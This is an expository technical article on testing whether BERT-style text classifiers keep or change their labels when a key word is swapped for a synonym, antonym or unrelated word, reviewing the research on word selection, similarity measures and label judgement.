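# Testing whether masked language models keep their classification when a key word is replaced by one with a distant meaning

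## What does it mean for a model to be robust to a word swap?

A word-swap test examines a text classifier, a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The tester replaces one important word in a text, runs the classifier on both versions and compares the two labels. Usually the new word is a synonym, and a good classifier should give both versions the same label. A less common variant uses a word whose meaning is far from the original's. Whether a good classifier should then keep the same label depends on how the swap changes the text, which makes the results harder to interpret.

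Many text classifiers are masked language models, which learn about language by recovering hidden or altered words from the words on both sides of them. The best known is BERT, which Google introduced in 2018. RoBERTa (2019) is a close relative trained with more compute, and ModernBERT (2024) is a redesign. These models are small and cheap to run. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ModernBERT, reports that they are still widely used for classification, for instance to detect toxic prompts to a larger model.

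### From masked words to a predicted label

BERT reads a text as a sequence of tokens, each a whole word or a piece of one. For example, it splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Its layers then recompute every vector from all the others, so each one reflects the words to its left and right.

The first stage of training, pretraining, needs no labels. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used text from books and English Wikipedia. Its training procedure picks 15% of token positions at random, and the model must predict the original token at each. The procedure replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. In the paper's example, "my dog is hairy", if the procedure picks "hairy", the model usually gets a mask in its place, but one time in ten it gets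 a random token, as in "my dog is apple", and must still predict "hairy". The procedure mixes these replacements because the mask token never appears in the texts the model later classifies, so training on masks alone would create a mismatch.

BERT is exposed to words with very wrong meanings during pretraining, before any such test. These words make up 1.5% of all pretraining tokens, and the training rewards the model for recovering the original word each time. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig and colleagues (2022) point out that predictions on these tokens must be "invariant to large changes in the input embeddings". An input embedding is the vector that represents a token at the model's input.

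There is little evidence that pretraining has a large effect in teaching such models to disregard a word that does not fit. Devlin and colleagues varied the mixture of masked, randomly replaced and unchanged tokens in pretraining and measured accuracy on MNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The usual mixture gave 84.2%, masks alone gave 84.3%, and random replacements alone gave 83.6%. Wettig and colleagues, who hid 40% of the tokens instead of 15%, found the mixture slightly worse than masks alone on four tasks out of five. The exception was SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, which they attribute to the unchanged tokens. All these figures measure accuracy on ordinary texts, and models with the same accuracy there could still respond differently to a swapped word.

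Pretraining recipes also differ between models. RoBERTa kept the 80-10-10 split. For ModernBERT, Warner and colleagues raised the share of selected tokens to 30% and dropped BERT's second pretraining task, predicting whether one passage follows another.

Pretraining produces a model that fills gaps. To turn it into a classifier, Devlin and colleagues place a special token at the start of every text and take its final vector, C, as a summary of the whole. They add one new layer, a matrix W with a row of weights for each label. Multiplying C by these weights gives one score per label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

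p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

In the smaller version of BERT, C holds 768 numbers, so a task with two labels adds 1,536 new weights to about 110 million existing ones. Fine-tuning, the second stage of training, uses labelled examples to adjust all the weights, old and new, so that the correct labels become more probable. The predicted label is the one with the highest probability.

A word swap therefore changes one input vector, or a few if the words break into several pieces. It can affect the label only through C, which also depends on every other word in the text. The swap may also change the model's probabilities without changing the label. For example, if the probability of "positive" falls from 0.99 to 0.55, the prediction is still "positive".

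### One review, three swaps

A review's true label is the one a competent human reader would give it under the task's definition. For the one-line review "The film is gripping from the first scene to the last," that label is positive. The key token, the one on which the label depends most, is "gripping." If "absorbing" replaces it, the review is still positive. If "tedious" replaces it, the review becomes negative. If "municipal" replaces it, the sentence no longer gives a verdict on the film.

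"Tedious" and "municipal" are both divergent replacements, which are words whose meaning is far from that of the original word. Replacing a word with another member of the same category, such as "Korean" with "Danish", is a different kind of swap. A divergent replacement does not always change the true label. If the review went on to say "I have already booked to see it again", the version with "municipal" would be odd but clearly favourable.

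The correct label can stay the same even when a word is replaced with its antonym. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give an example from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. The first sentence says that the weather is great and we should go out and have fun. The second says that we should have some outdoor activities. Changing "great" to "bad" makes the first sentence strange, but the second still follows from it.

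Research on altered texts usually assumes that the alteration preserves both the meaning and the label, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*. Under that assumption, a robust model is one whose output does not change. Divergent replacements break the assumption, which leaves four possible outcomes, depending on whether the correct label changes and whether the model's output changes. Chen and colleagues call a model "fickle" if its output changes when the label does not, and "obstinate" if its output stays the same when the label changes.

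| | Predicted label stays the same | Predicted label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True label stays the same** | Correct | Error: fickle example |
| **True label changes** | Error: obstinate example | Correct, if the task has only two labels |

When a classifier keeps its label after a word swap, it is right if the true label also stayed the same and wrong if the swap changed it. Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews correctly and then keeps its label on 80 of them after a swap. If the swaps left every true label alone, it made 20 errors. If they reversed every true label, it made 80. If they reversed exactly half, it made between 30 and 70 errors, and the count of unchanged predictions isn't enough to narrow that range.

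*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a classifier that assigns every input the same label. No alteration can change its prediction, so it is perfectly robust by the usual standard. It is also useless, and it gives the wrong label whenever an alteration changes the true label of an input it had classified correctly.

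### Fickle and obstinate examples, defined

The formal definitions need a labelling oracle, an idealised source that returns the true label of any text. In practice a group of human readers stands in for it. Write f(x) for the label that the model predicts for a text x, O(x) for the label that the oracle gives, and x′ for the altered text. Chen and colleagues start from a text that the model classifies correctly, so that f(x) = O(x), and from a fixed set of permitted alterations. Then:

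- x′ is a **fickle example** if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and O(x′) = O(x);
- x′ is an **obstinate example** if f(x′) = f(x) and O(x′) ≠ O(x).

In both cases f(x′) ≠ O(x′), so the model is wrong about the altered text. The condition on the original text guarantees this. Without it, a model could wrongly label the "gripping" review negative, then correctly predict "negative" after the swap to "tedious". The prediction would stay the same while the true label changed, but the model would have made no new error.

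With three or more labels, a swap can change both the true label and the prediction, but to different labels. In natural language inference, where the usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral, a swap might turn a true entailment into a contradiction while the prediction changes to neutral. The prediction is wrong, but the altered text is neither fickle nor obstinate by these definitions.

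Chen and colleagues looked for fickle examples among synonym swaps and obstinate ones among antonym swaps. One of their obstinate examples comes from a BERT model that classifies whether two questions are duplicates. The model assigned a 92.2% probability of being duplicates to a pair of questions about the difference between analog and digital systems. When "difference" was replaced with "sameness" in one of the questions, the probability rose to 97.6%. But the conditions for fickle and obstinate examples refer only to labels, so a divergent replacement can produce either kind of error. If a model changed its classification after the swap from great to bad weather, that would be a fickle example made with an antonym.

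Whether an error counts as obstinate or fickle also depends on the original sentence. Suppose a model labels "The film is tedious from the first scene to the last" as positive. A tester who started from the "gripping" version would call this error obstinate, while one who started from a version with "boring", which the model correctly labelled negative, would call it fickle. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that the same faulty input to an image classifier can be either kind of error, depending on the reference point. A word-swap test therefore measures errors relative to the originals the tester chose.

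### Where the distinction comes from

The idea is older than these names. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) contrasted oversensitivity with "overstability". They noted that faint noise doesn't change what an image shows, but changing one word can drastically alter what a paragraph means. Their test added a distracting sentence to a passage. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model correctly answered John Elway. It answered Jeff Dean after they added a sentence about a Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

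Jia and Liang diagnosed overstability because the model failed to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely resembles such a sentence. In later terminology, the altered passage is a fickle example, because the prediction changed although the correct answer did not. "Overstability" describes a supposed cause. The later terms describe only what happened to the labels, which the tester can observe, so they are safer for a word-swap test.

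Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, ran a test closer to a word swap. They separated changes that should not alter a dialogue system's reply from changes that should, and the second group included antonym swaps, such as "install" to "uninstall". On technical-support chats, they scored how well a model's replies matched the reference replies to the original messages. This score should fall after an antonym swap. For one model, it went from 5.94 to 5.85 on technical verbs and from 3.52 to 3.56 on technical nouns, and neither change was significant. These results are only suggestive on their own, because scores that low have little room to fall. The model was also a recurrent network that generates text, which is a different design from BERT.

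In the same year, Jacobsen and colleagues showed how far such insensitivity can go in image classifiers. They built a network that can run backwards, in which only part of the final output determines the class probabilities. They combined that part from one image with the rest of the output from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second image but received exactly the class probabilities of the first.

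Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that making a model less sensitive to changes that don't affect the correct label can make it miss changes that do. They examined a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep predicting the original image's correct label under any alteration below a certain size. Within that size limit, they altered digits by hand so that people would read a different digit, and the classifier agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time. Chen and colleagues later reported a similar trade-off between synonym and antonym swaps in BERT and RoBERTa.

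The cause, according to Tramèr and colleagues, is a mismatch between distance and label. A distance measure would be reliable only if every input were closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. They prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. The same reasoning applies to texts. However a tester measures the distance in meaning between "gripping" and its replacement, they cannot determine from that distance whether the review's true label has changed.

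### Swaps that leave no correct label

The "municipal" review fits none of the four outcomes because neither "positive" nor "negative" is the right label for it. Tramèr and colleagues handle such inputs by letting the oracle return an extra value, ⊥, for anything a person could not label. Their counterpart of an obstinate example requires the new true label to differ from the old one and not to be ⊥. Without the second requirement, a tester could count every nonsensical input that left the prediction unchanged as a missed change of meaning.

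Researchers have proposed different standards for inputs of this kind. Niu and Bansal consider changed messages that no longer match any action a dialogue system could take to complete its task. They hold that the system should still change its reply, and could say that it cannot help. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, expect a reliable classifier to have low confidence and to repeat its earlier label only as often as chance would. The second standard suits a two-label task better, because a model that always switched from "positive" to "negative" on meaningless reviews would be no more sensible than one that never did. The classification layer that Devlin and colleagues added to BERT also has no way to decline, because softmax divides all the probability among the available labels, so the model must label the "municipal" review either "positive" or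 "negative".

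## How are the word and its distant replacement chosen?

In the one-line review, "gripping" is clearly the key word, and "tedious" and "municipal" are clearly far from it in meaning. But a test set may contain thousands of texts, most of them longer and less clear-cut, so a tester needs one rule for picking the key word and another for picking its replacement. Both rules limit what the tester can conclude from whether a label changes.

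### Finding the word that the model uses

Most automatic rules come from adversarial attacks, which are programs that search for small alterations that make a classifier err. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced an attack called TextFooler, which deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. Write F(X) for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of a text X. The importance of a word w is then

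I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w)

If the deletion also changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. Suppose that deleting "gripping" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.40. The prediction is now "negative", whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.60, so the score is 0.59 + 0.59 = 1.18. TextFooler needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights.

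After ranking the words, TextFooler discards stop words (very common words such as "the" and "when") because replacing them tends to break the grammar. Its stop-word lists also include "none". Discarding it is a risk in a test with divergent replacements, since a small negative word can decide the true label.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to attack BERT classifiers. It replaces the word with a mask token instead of deleting it, then measures how much the correct label's logit (its score before softmax) falls. Either method makes the classifier judge unnatural text, with a gap in the grammar or a mask token it never saw in fine-tuning. Both methods can also miss an important word when another word in the text supports the same label. If a review calls a film both "gripping" and "absorbing", removing either word leaves the other to support the label, so both may get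 low importance scores.

A tester who has the model's weights can avoid editing the text at all. The gradient-times-embedding score uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly. *GlobEnc* (2022) gives the formula for token i as

sᵢ = ‖ (∂y_c/∂eᵢ) ⊙ eᵢ ‖₂

Here eᵢ is the token's input embedding and y_c is the model's score for the true class. The gradient ∂y_c/∂eᵢ has as many entries as eᵢ, and ⊙ means multiplying the two entry by entry. The bars mean the length of the result, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With an embedding of (2, −1) and a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), the product is (0.6, −0.4) and the token's score is √0.52, or about 0.72.

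One backward pass gives the scores of all tokens at once. But each score is a length, which is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word supports the label or counts against it. It also measures the effect of a tiny change in the embedding, whereas a swap replaces the whole embedding.

These scoring methods can give different results, and one way to compare them is to use a model whose key word is already known. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) did this by planting shortcut words in the training data, so that the classifier would learn to rely on them, and then checking whether each method ranked those words highest. The methods included plain gradients, gradient times embedding, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of a text. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) uses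 the length of the plain gradient because it was the most faithful method for BERT in that test. *GlobEnc*, however, counts gradient times embedding among the most accurate gradient-based scores. A cautious tester would compute both scores and treat a word as key only if it ranks high on each.

### Finding the word that the label depends on

The easiest way to choose a word without consulting the model is to use a word list. A sentiment lexicon gives the usual polarity of each word, and the tester replaces whichever listed word appears in the text. In a narrow domain, a list may already exist. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, worked with dialogue systems whose designers had listed the values a customer could ask for, such as "cheap" or "expensive" for price and "Chinese" or "Indian" for food. However, lists don't account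 for context, so a tester using one that marks "predictable" as negative would also select the word in a review that praises a car's predictable steering.

Human marking avoids this problem. Annotators read a text with its label and mark the words that justify the label. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) reports agreement of 0.84 for film reviews, 0.64 for sentences that break a rule of grammar, and 0.46 for hateful or offensive posts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Annotators marked an average of about 3, 15 and 9 words respectively, so the idea of a single key token fits short film reviews much better than the other two tasks.

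Mihaila also compared the words that people marked with those selected by thirteen automatic scoring methods applied to BERT, using only texts that BERT had labelled correctly. Each method selected as many top-scoring words as people marked on average. Mihaila measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the method selected. The best existing method reached 0.350 on film reviews and 0.396 on hateful posts. In the reviews, people had marked only about a third of the words that the best method selected.

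The mismatch may arise because BERT relies on other words or because the scores misreport what it relies on, and these figures can't separate the two explanations. Mihaila's own method scored higher, at 0.398 and 0.473, but it learned from human marks, so it predicts what a person would mark, not what BERT uses.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) kept the human-marked words and took away the rest of the text. They subtracted the classifier's probability for the correct label on the marked words alone from its probability on the full text, so a positive result means that the unmarked words helped. In one film review, the marked words "the greatest family-oriented" produced a higher probability of "positive" than the whole sentence did, so the other words lowered that probability. Across six datasets, the difference was positive overall for BERT and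 negative overall for ModernBERT. The same marked words can therefore affect two masked language models differently, although part of the difference may come from how each model handles a text reduced to fragments. Kamp and colleagues got similar scores whether they removed the unmarked words or masked them.

Model-based selection and human marking test different things, so they lead to different conclusions. Suppose a classifier has learned that reviews containing "scene" are usually positive. The word is then a dataset cue, a surface feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset without being a reason for it. A deletion score might select "scene", and replacing it with "corridor" might turn the prediction negative. Because the true label has not changed, the result is a fickle example and good evidence that the model relied on the cue. It does not show whether the prediction would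 change if the review's verdict were reversed. To test that, the tester needs to replace the word a human reader would mark, "gripping", with a word such as "tedious".

Selecting words by the model's own score should also change more labels than selecting them at random, because the score favors words whose removal shifts the prediction. Each model then gets its own set of altered texts, so human marking, which gives every model the same texts, is a better basis for comparing models such as BERT and ModernBERT.

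### Sources of distant words

WordNet, a database of English, groups words by sense and lists synonyms, broader terms and, for some words, antonyms. A tester can look up the key word and take an antonym, but must first decide which sense the text uses. In "the acting is hard to fault", replacing "hard" with its antonym "easy" turns the praise into criticism, while "soft", another antonym, produces nonsense.

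Periti, Cassotti and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements*, avoided this problem by using SemCor, a collection of texts in which words are already labelled with their WordNet senses. They took at most ten sentences per sense and replaced one word in each with a synonym, an antonym, a broader term or a random word of the same part of speech, which gave them about 4,650 examples. They point out that some antonyms fit a sentence as well as the original word does, such as "hate" for "love" in "I love you", while others clash with the rest of the sentence, as when someone burns their tongue because the coffee was too cold.

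The replacement can also be another member of the same category, such as "dog" for "cat". The text usually stays grammatical and plausible, but the effect on the true label depends on the task. Replacing "Chinese" with "Indian" in a restaurant review doesn't change whether the review is positive or negative. In a system that records what kind of restaurant a customer wants, the same swap changes the correct answer, so Mrkšić and colleagues treated all the values in such a system's list of options as antonyms of one another.

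Random vocabulary words need no dictionary and are easy to redraw when repeating the test. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) ranked BERT's tokens by frequency in the classifier's training data, then drew common words from ranks 50 to 550 and rare words from ranks 10,000 to 10,500. They skipped the top 50 because these are mostly stop words. Random draws often produce texts with no true label, like the "municipal" review, and occasionally produce a word with a strong polarity of its own.

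A masked language model can generate replacements that fit the word's place in the sentence. *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM*, part of the attack toolkit TextAttack, offers two procedures. The first masks the word and takes the model's most probable predictions, by default up to 50, each with a probability of at least 0.0005. The second, from BERT-Attack, leaves the word visible. Li and colleagues designed it this way because they wanted replacements close to the original meaning, and if "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. A tester looking for distant words would do better to mask.

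Li and colleagues also had to remove antonyms from the proposals in sentiment tasks, because BERT's predictions do not distinguish them from synonyms. They did this with a dictionary, which a tester could instead use to keep only the antonyms.

The remaining option is to represent words as vectors and accept only replacements whose similarity to the original word falls below a threshold. TextFooler does the opposite and takes up to 50 of the nearest words with a similarity above 0.7. Both rules depend on how well the similarity score reflects meaning.

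### Cosine similarity and antonyms

The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

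In an invented example with two-entry vectors, "gripping" is (3, 4), "tedious" is (4, 3) and "municipal" is (4, −3). Each vector has a length of 5. The similarity of "gripping" and "tedious" is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and that of "gripping" and "municipal" is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. A rule that accepted only words with a similarity below 0.5 would accept "municipal" and reject "tedious", although only "tedious" reverses the review.

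Real word vectors behave much like this because training places words close together if they appear in similar contexts, and opposites do. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, Mrkšić and colleagues found that "west" was the nearest neighbour of "east", and that "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were both among the five nearest to "expensive". Members of the same category also end up close together for this reason. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes that "cat" and "dog" can have similarity scores as high as those of true synonyms, and cites studies that found the same weakness in the vectors of transformers, the family of models that includes BERT.

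Periti and colleagues measured how much replacing a word changes its vector in BERT and two multilingual relatives. They took the cosine distance (one minus the similarity) between the vectors of the original word and its replacement in the same sentence, and divided it by the average distance for random replacements. A value of 1 means the replacement is as far from the original as a random word is on average. For nouns, adjectives and adverbs, both synonyms and antonyms began at about 0.6 to 0.8 in the first layer and fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. In later layers, synonyms were closer than antonyms for nouns and adjectives, but not for adverbs. Broader terms for nouns, such as "fruit" for "banana", were consistently farther away than antonyms, so ranking replacements by this distance would treat a broader term as a bigger change than an opposite.

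### What counter-fitting changes

Mrkšić and colleagues designed counter-fitting to correct ordinary word vectors. It starts from finished vectors and lists of known synonyms and antonyms, then adjusts the vectors to reduce a cost with three parts. Write d for the cosine distance between two words:

- for each antonym pair, the cost is max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the words apart until their similarity falls to 0;
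- for each synonym pair, the cost is max(0, d), which pulls the words together;
- for each pair of words that were neighbours at the start, the cost is any increase in their distance, which preserves most of the original arrangement.

In the invented example, the distance between "gripping" and "tedious" is 0.04. If they were listed as antonyms, they would add 0.96 to the loss, and the procedure would turn their vectors away from each other.

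The lists, from WordNet and a database of paraphrases, held 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. Afterwards, the neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". SimLex-999 is a set of word pairs that people have ranked by similarity of meaning. GloVe's correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58, and that of a stronger set of vectors rose from 0.69 to 0.74. The average human annotator's correlation with the final ranking was 0.78.

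The improvement extends to some words outside the lists, but not all. Mrkšić and colleagues examined seventeen of the worst errors in the stronger vectors. Counter-fitting repaired eight, including five pairs that were on neither list. "Bride" and "groom" were still too close afterwards, as were "breakfast" and "dinner".

The antonym penalty in counter-fitting drops to zero once the two words' vectors are at right angles, which is also roughly where unrelated words lie. Low similarity between counter-fitted vectors can therefore identify a distant word for a divergent replacement, but it can't distinguish an opposite like "tedious" from an unrelated word like "municipal".

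### What synonym programs actually insert

Many published robustness results come from attacks that are meant to replace words with synonyms. Chiang and Lee checked the replacements and found that most were not synonyms of the original word as used in the text. One attack, PWWS, takes its replacements from WordNet's synonym lists and applies no further filter on meaning or grammar. They examined 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered until a BERT topic classifier mislabelled them. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms in the sense the text used, 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word.

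PWWS can choose a replacement that doesn't fit the sentence because it pools the synonyms that WordNet lists separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, so "commend" would fit, but PWWS could also choose "urge", which belongs to a different sense. In one altered item, "lineage" replaced "blood" in a sentence about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood.

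These percentages are approximate. An appendix table gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the same attack and the same number of swaps. The researchers also used software to identify the sense of each word, and WordNet divides senses so finely that a sentence can still be understandable after a mismatched swap. For example, "around the cosmos" is an odd but understandable replacement for "around the world". The percentages don't measure whether human readers accept such swaps.

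Chiang and Lee then looked at the lists from which other attacks choose replacement words. For each word that TextFooler had changed in the same news dataset, they collected 30 candidates in three ways and sorted them by type with WordNet. The table gives the average number of each type among the 30.

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
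|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Chiang and Lee describe the last column as mostly unrelated words, though they did not ask people to rate them. For "Private" in a headline about a private team's spaceflight, BERT with the word masked proposed "google", "ukrainian" and "baltimore". With the word visible, its proposals included "personal" and "independent", and also "public", an antonym. (Chiang and Lee list BERT-Attack under the masked method, but Li and colleagues state that they leave the word visible.)

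A masked model therefore produces many unrelated words but few opposites, with about one antonym in every 500 candidates. The rate might be higher for film reviews, since many words in news headlines have no antonym. If most of the candidates in an older "synonym" attack were also unrelated words, its results partly describe how a classifier responds to replacements with distant meanings.

### Whether similarity filters catch distant words

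Attacks usually pass candidate replacements through a similarity filter. Chiang and Lee tested two kinds, one of which compares the original word with its replacement in counter-fitted vectors. They measured how well a threshold on the similarity score separated right-sense synonyms from one other type of word at a time, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Separation was 0.980 for antonyms, 0.900 for common random words and 0.919 for rare ones, but only 0.627 for synonyms of the wrong sense. It was 0.433 for other forms of the same word, which tended to have higher similarity scores than right-sense synonyms.

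Low similarity in counter-fitted vectors does pick out antonyms and random words, so it is fairly useful to a tester who wants distant words. The figure for antonyms probably overstates how well the method works, because Chiang and Lee took their antonyms from WordNet, which was one of the sources Mrkšić and colleagues had used to push antonyms apart. Antonyms missing from the lists used for counter-fitting may be harder to detect.

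The other kind of filter compares whole passages. A sentence encoder turns the original and the altered version into one vector each, and the filter rejects the swap if the vectors' cosine similarity is too low. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each news item, using one type of replacement at a time, and compared the seven words on either side of the latest swap. Their main encoder was the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses.

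The similarity scores hardly reflected changes in meaning. With common random words, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80 even after several swaps, while attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Antonyms followed almost the same curve as synonyms. The score ranges for the different types of swap overlapped so much that no threshold could separate acceptable swaps from bad ones. Similarities were even higher when the researchers compared whole news items instead of short windows, because more of the text was identical.

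Among the other encoders, two small models trained on a dataset of human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better on average, but two stronger general-purpose encoders did not solve the problem, and one of them behaved much like the Universal Sentence Encoder. High sentence similarity is therefore weak evidence that a swap preserved the meaning.

### Shared wording against changed meaning in newer models

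Newer and much larger models still have this weakness. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested them on sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that keeps most of the original's words but changes the meaning. A model passes if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

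Models trained to produce text embeddings were almost perfect when the distractor changed a name, such as "Justin Fleming" to "Andrew Durante". They struggled when it changed only an attribute or a relation, as an antonym swap does. One distractor replaced "open pizza boxes" with "closed pizza boxes", and another moved a motorcycle from inside a building to outside it.

Most of the models in this study were large text generators or embedding models built from them, so the results are more about tools for measuring meaning than about BERT-type classifiers. But Rizwan and colleagues also tested BERTScore with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. BERTScore rates a summary by matching its word vectors with those of a reference. For 500 news articles, they compared the proper summary with a text that reused the article's words without summarising it. BERTScore rated the second text at least as highly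 as the summary in 64% of cases.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, reports a worse failure in a working product that was supposed to raise an alarm if the cosine similarity between two versions of an instruction fell below 0.60. Frias made 56 edits that broke the meaning, and the product missed all of them. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.9608.

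Frias also shows that the way researchers build such comparisons can exaggerate the fault. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by rewriting most of it. In Frias's texts, natural reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, compared with about 6% for faithful rewrites. Any encoder that responds to wording will therefore rate the reversals as closer to the original. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders ranked the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of pairings. The study is small, with ten pairs per condition, but the objection also applies to Rizwan and colleagues' sets of three. Their results show that wording often outweighs meaning when the two conflict, but not that the vectors contain no information about meaning.

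Word-swap tests resemble Frias's matched comparison, because a synonym swap and an antonym swap leave the same number of words unchanged. A good encoder may therefore correctly rate the synonym swap as closer to the original text. A fixed similarity threshold is harder to justify, because the best one shifted by between 0.11 and 0.56 depending on how many words the texts shared. A tester can use similarity to rank candidates for the same slot, but no particular score proves that the meaning has changed or stayed the same.

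### What to hold fixed

A changed label is hard to interpret if the new word differs from the old one in several ways. The remedy is a control swap, which preserves the old word's meaning but otherwise resembles the divergent replacement. If "tedious" is the divergent replacement for "gripping", "absorbing" could be the control, provided that it matches "tedious" on the following points.

- Part of speech. TextFooler keeps only candidates that a tagging program assigns to the same part of speech as the original, and Periti and colleagues imposed the same condition.
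- Grammar. The new word needs the same number or tense, and a neighbouring word may have to change too, as when "a gripping film" becomes "an appalling film". Software is a poor judge of this. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, and the checker LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors.
- Rarity. Both replacements should come from the same frequency band, ideally counted in the classifier's own training data, because an unfamiliar word can change a label whatever it means.
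- Number of tokens. A rare word may break into several pieces, and models split words differently, so the tester has to count with the tokenizer of each model. Extra tokens also shift everything after them. When Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted either "not" or a meaningless article into sentences, one encoder sometimes produced a nearly opposite vector in both cases, which they attribute to the shift in position.
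- Position. Both replacements should go into the same slot of the same text. Across texts, the tester should check that antonym swaps do not fall mostly in short sentences or near the beginning while random swaps fall elsewhere. In long texts, the slot must also lie within the model's length limit, often 512 tokens for BERT, or the model will never receive the new word.

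## Who decides whether the correct label has changed?

After a tester replaces "gripping" with "tedious", someone has to decide the correct label for the new review. Some testers assume it from the type of swap, some derive it from a rule or template they wrote in advance, and some ask people to read the altered text. Asking people is slowest, but the other two methods can give the wrong label often enough to distort a result.

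### Assuming the label from the type of swap

An antonym doesn't always change the correct label, and a synonym doesn't always preserve it, contrary to the usual assumption on which Chen and colleagues built their test. In their weather example, changing "great" to "bad" leaves the entailment intact because it rests on the suggestion to go out, not on the weather. A model that keeps predicting entailment is right, but a test that treats every antonym swap as a label change would record an obstinate error. Similarly, "competition" is a synonym of "race", but not in "the whole race of human kind".

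Chen and colleagues reduced the risk that the correct label would stay the same by choosing which items to attack. In natural language inference they left out neutral pairs, because an antonym may well leave a neutral pair neutral. Among pairs of questions they attacked only duplicates, because replacing a word in one question with its antonym usually makes duplicates differ in meaning but rarely makes two different questions the same. They also allowed only one antonym per item.

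Negating a sentence often leaves its correct label unchanged. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) negated sentences from film reviews and asked people to label the results. The label changed in 53% of cases. A perfect classifier would keep its label on the other 47%, but a tester who assumed that negation always reverses the label would count those correct answers as errors. The negations included weak ones such as "seldom" and double ones such as "not unafraid", so the rate for plain antonym swaps may be higher.

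### Deriving the label from a rule

A more careful tester writes a rule for one kind of edit in one task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool modelled on software testing. In an invariance test, the edit should leave the prediction unchanged, while in a directional test it should move the prediction in a stated direction or to a stated label. Neither test needs the true label of the original text, so the tester can use unlabelled data. In one invariance test, Ribeiro and colleagues changed place names in unlabelled tweets to airlines, which should not affect the sentiment. BERT failed on 7.6% of these tests and RoBERTa on 6.4%.

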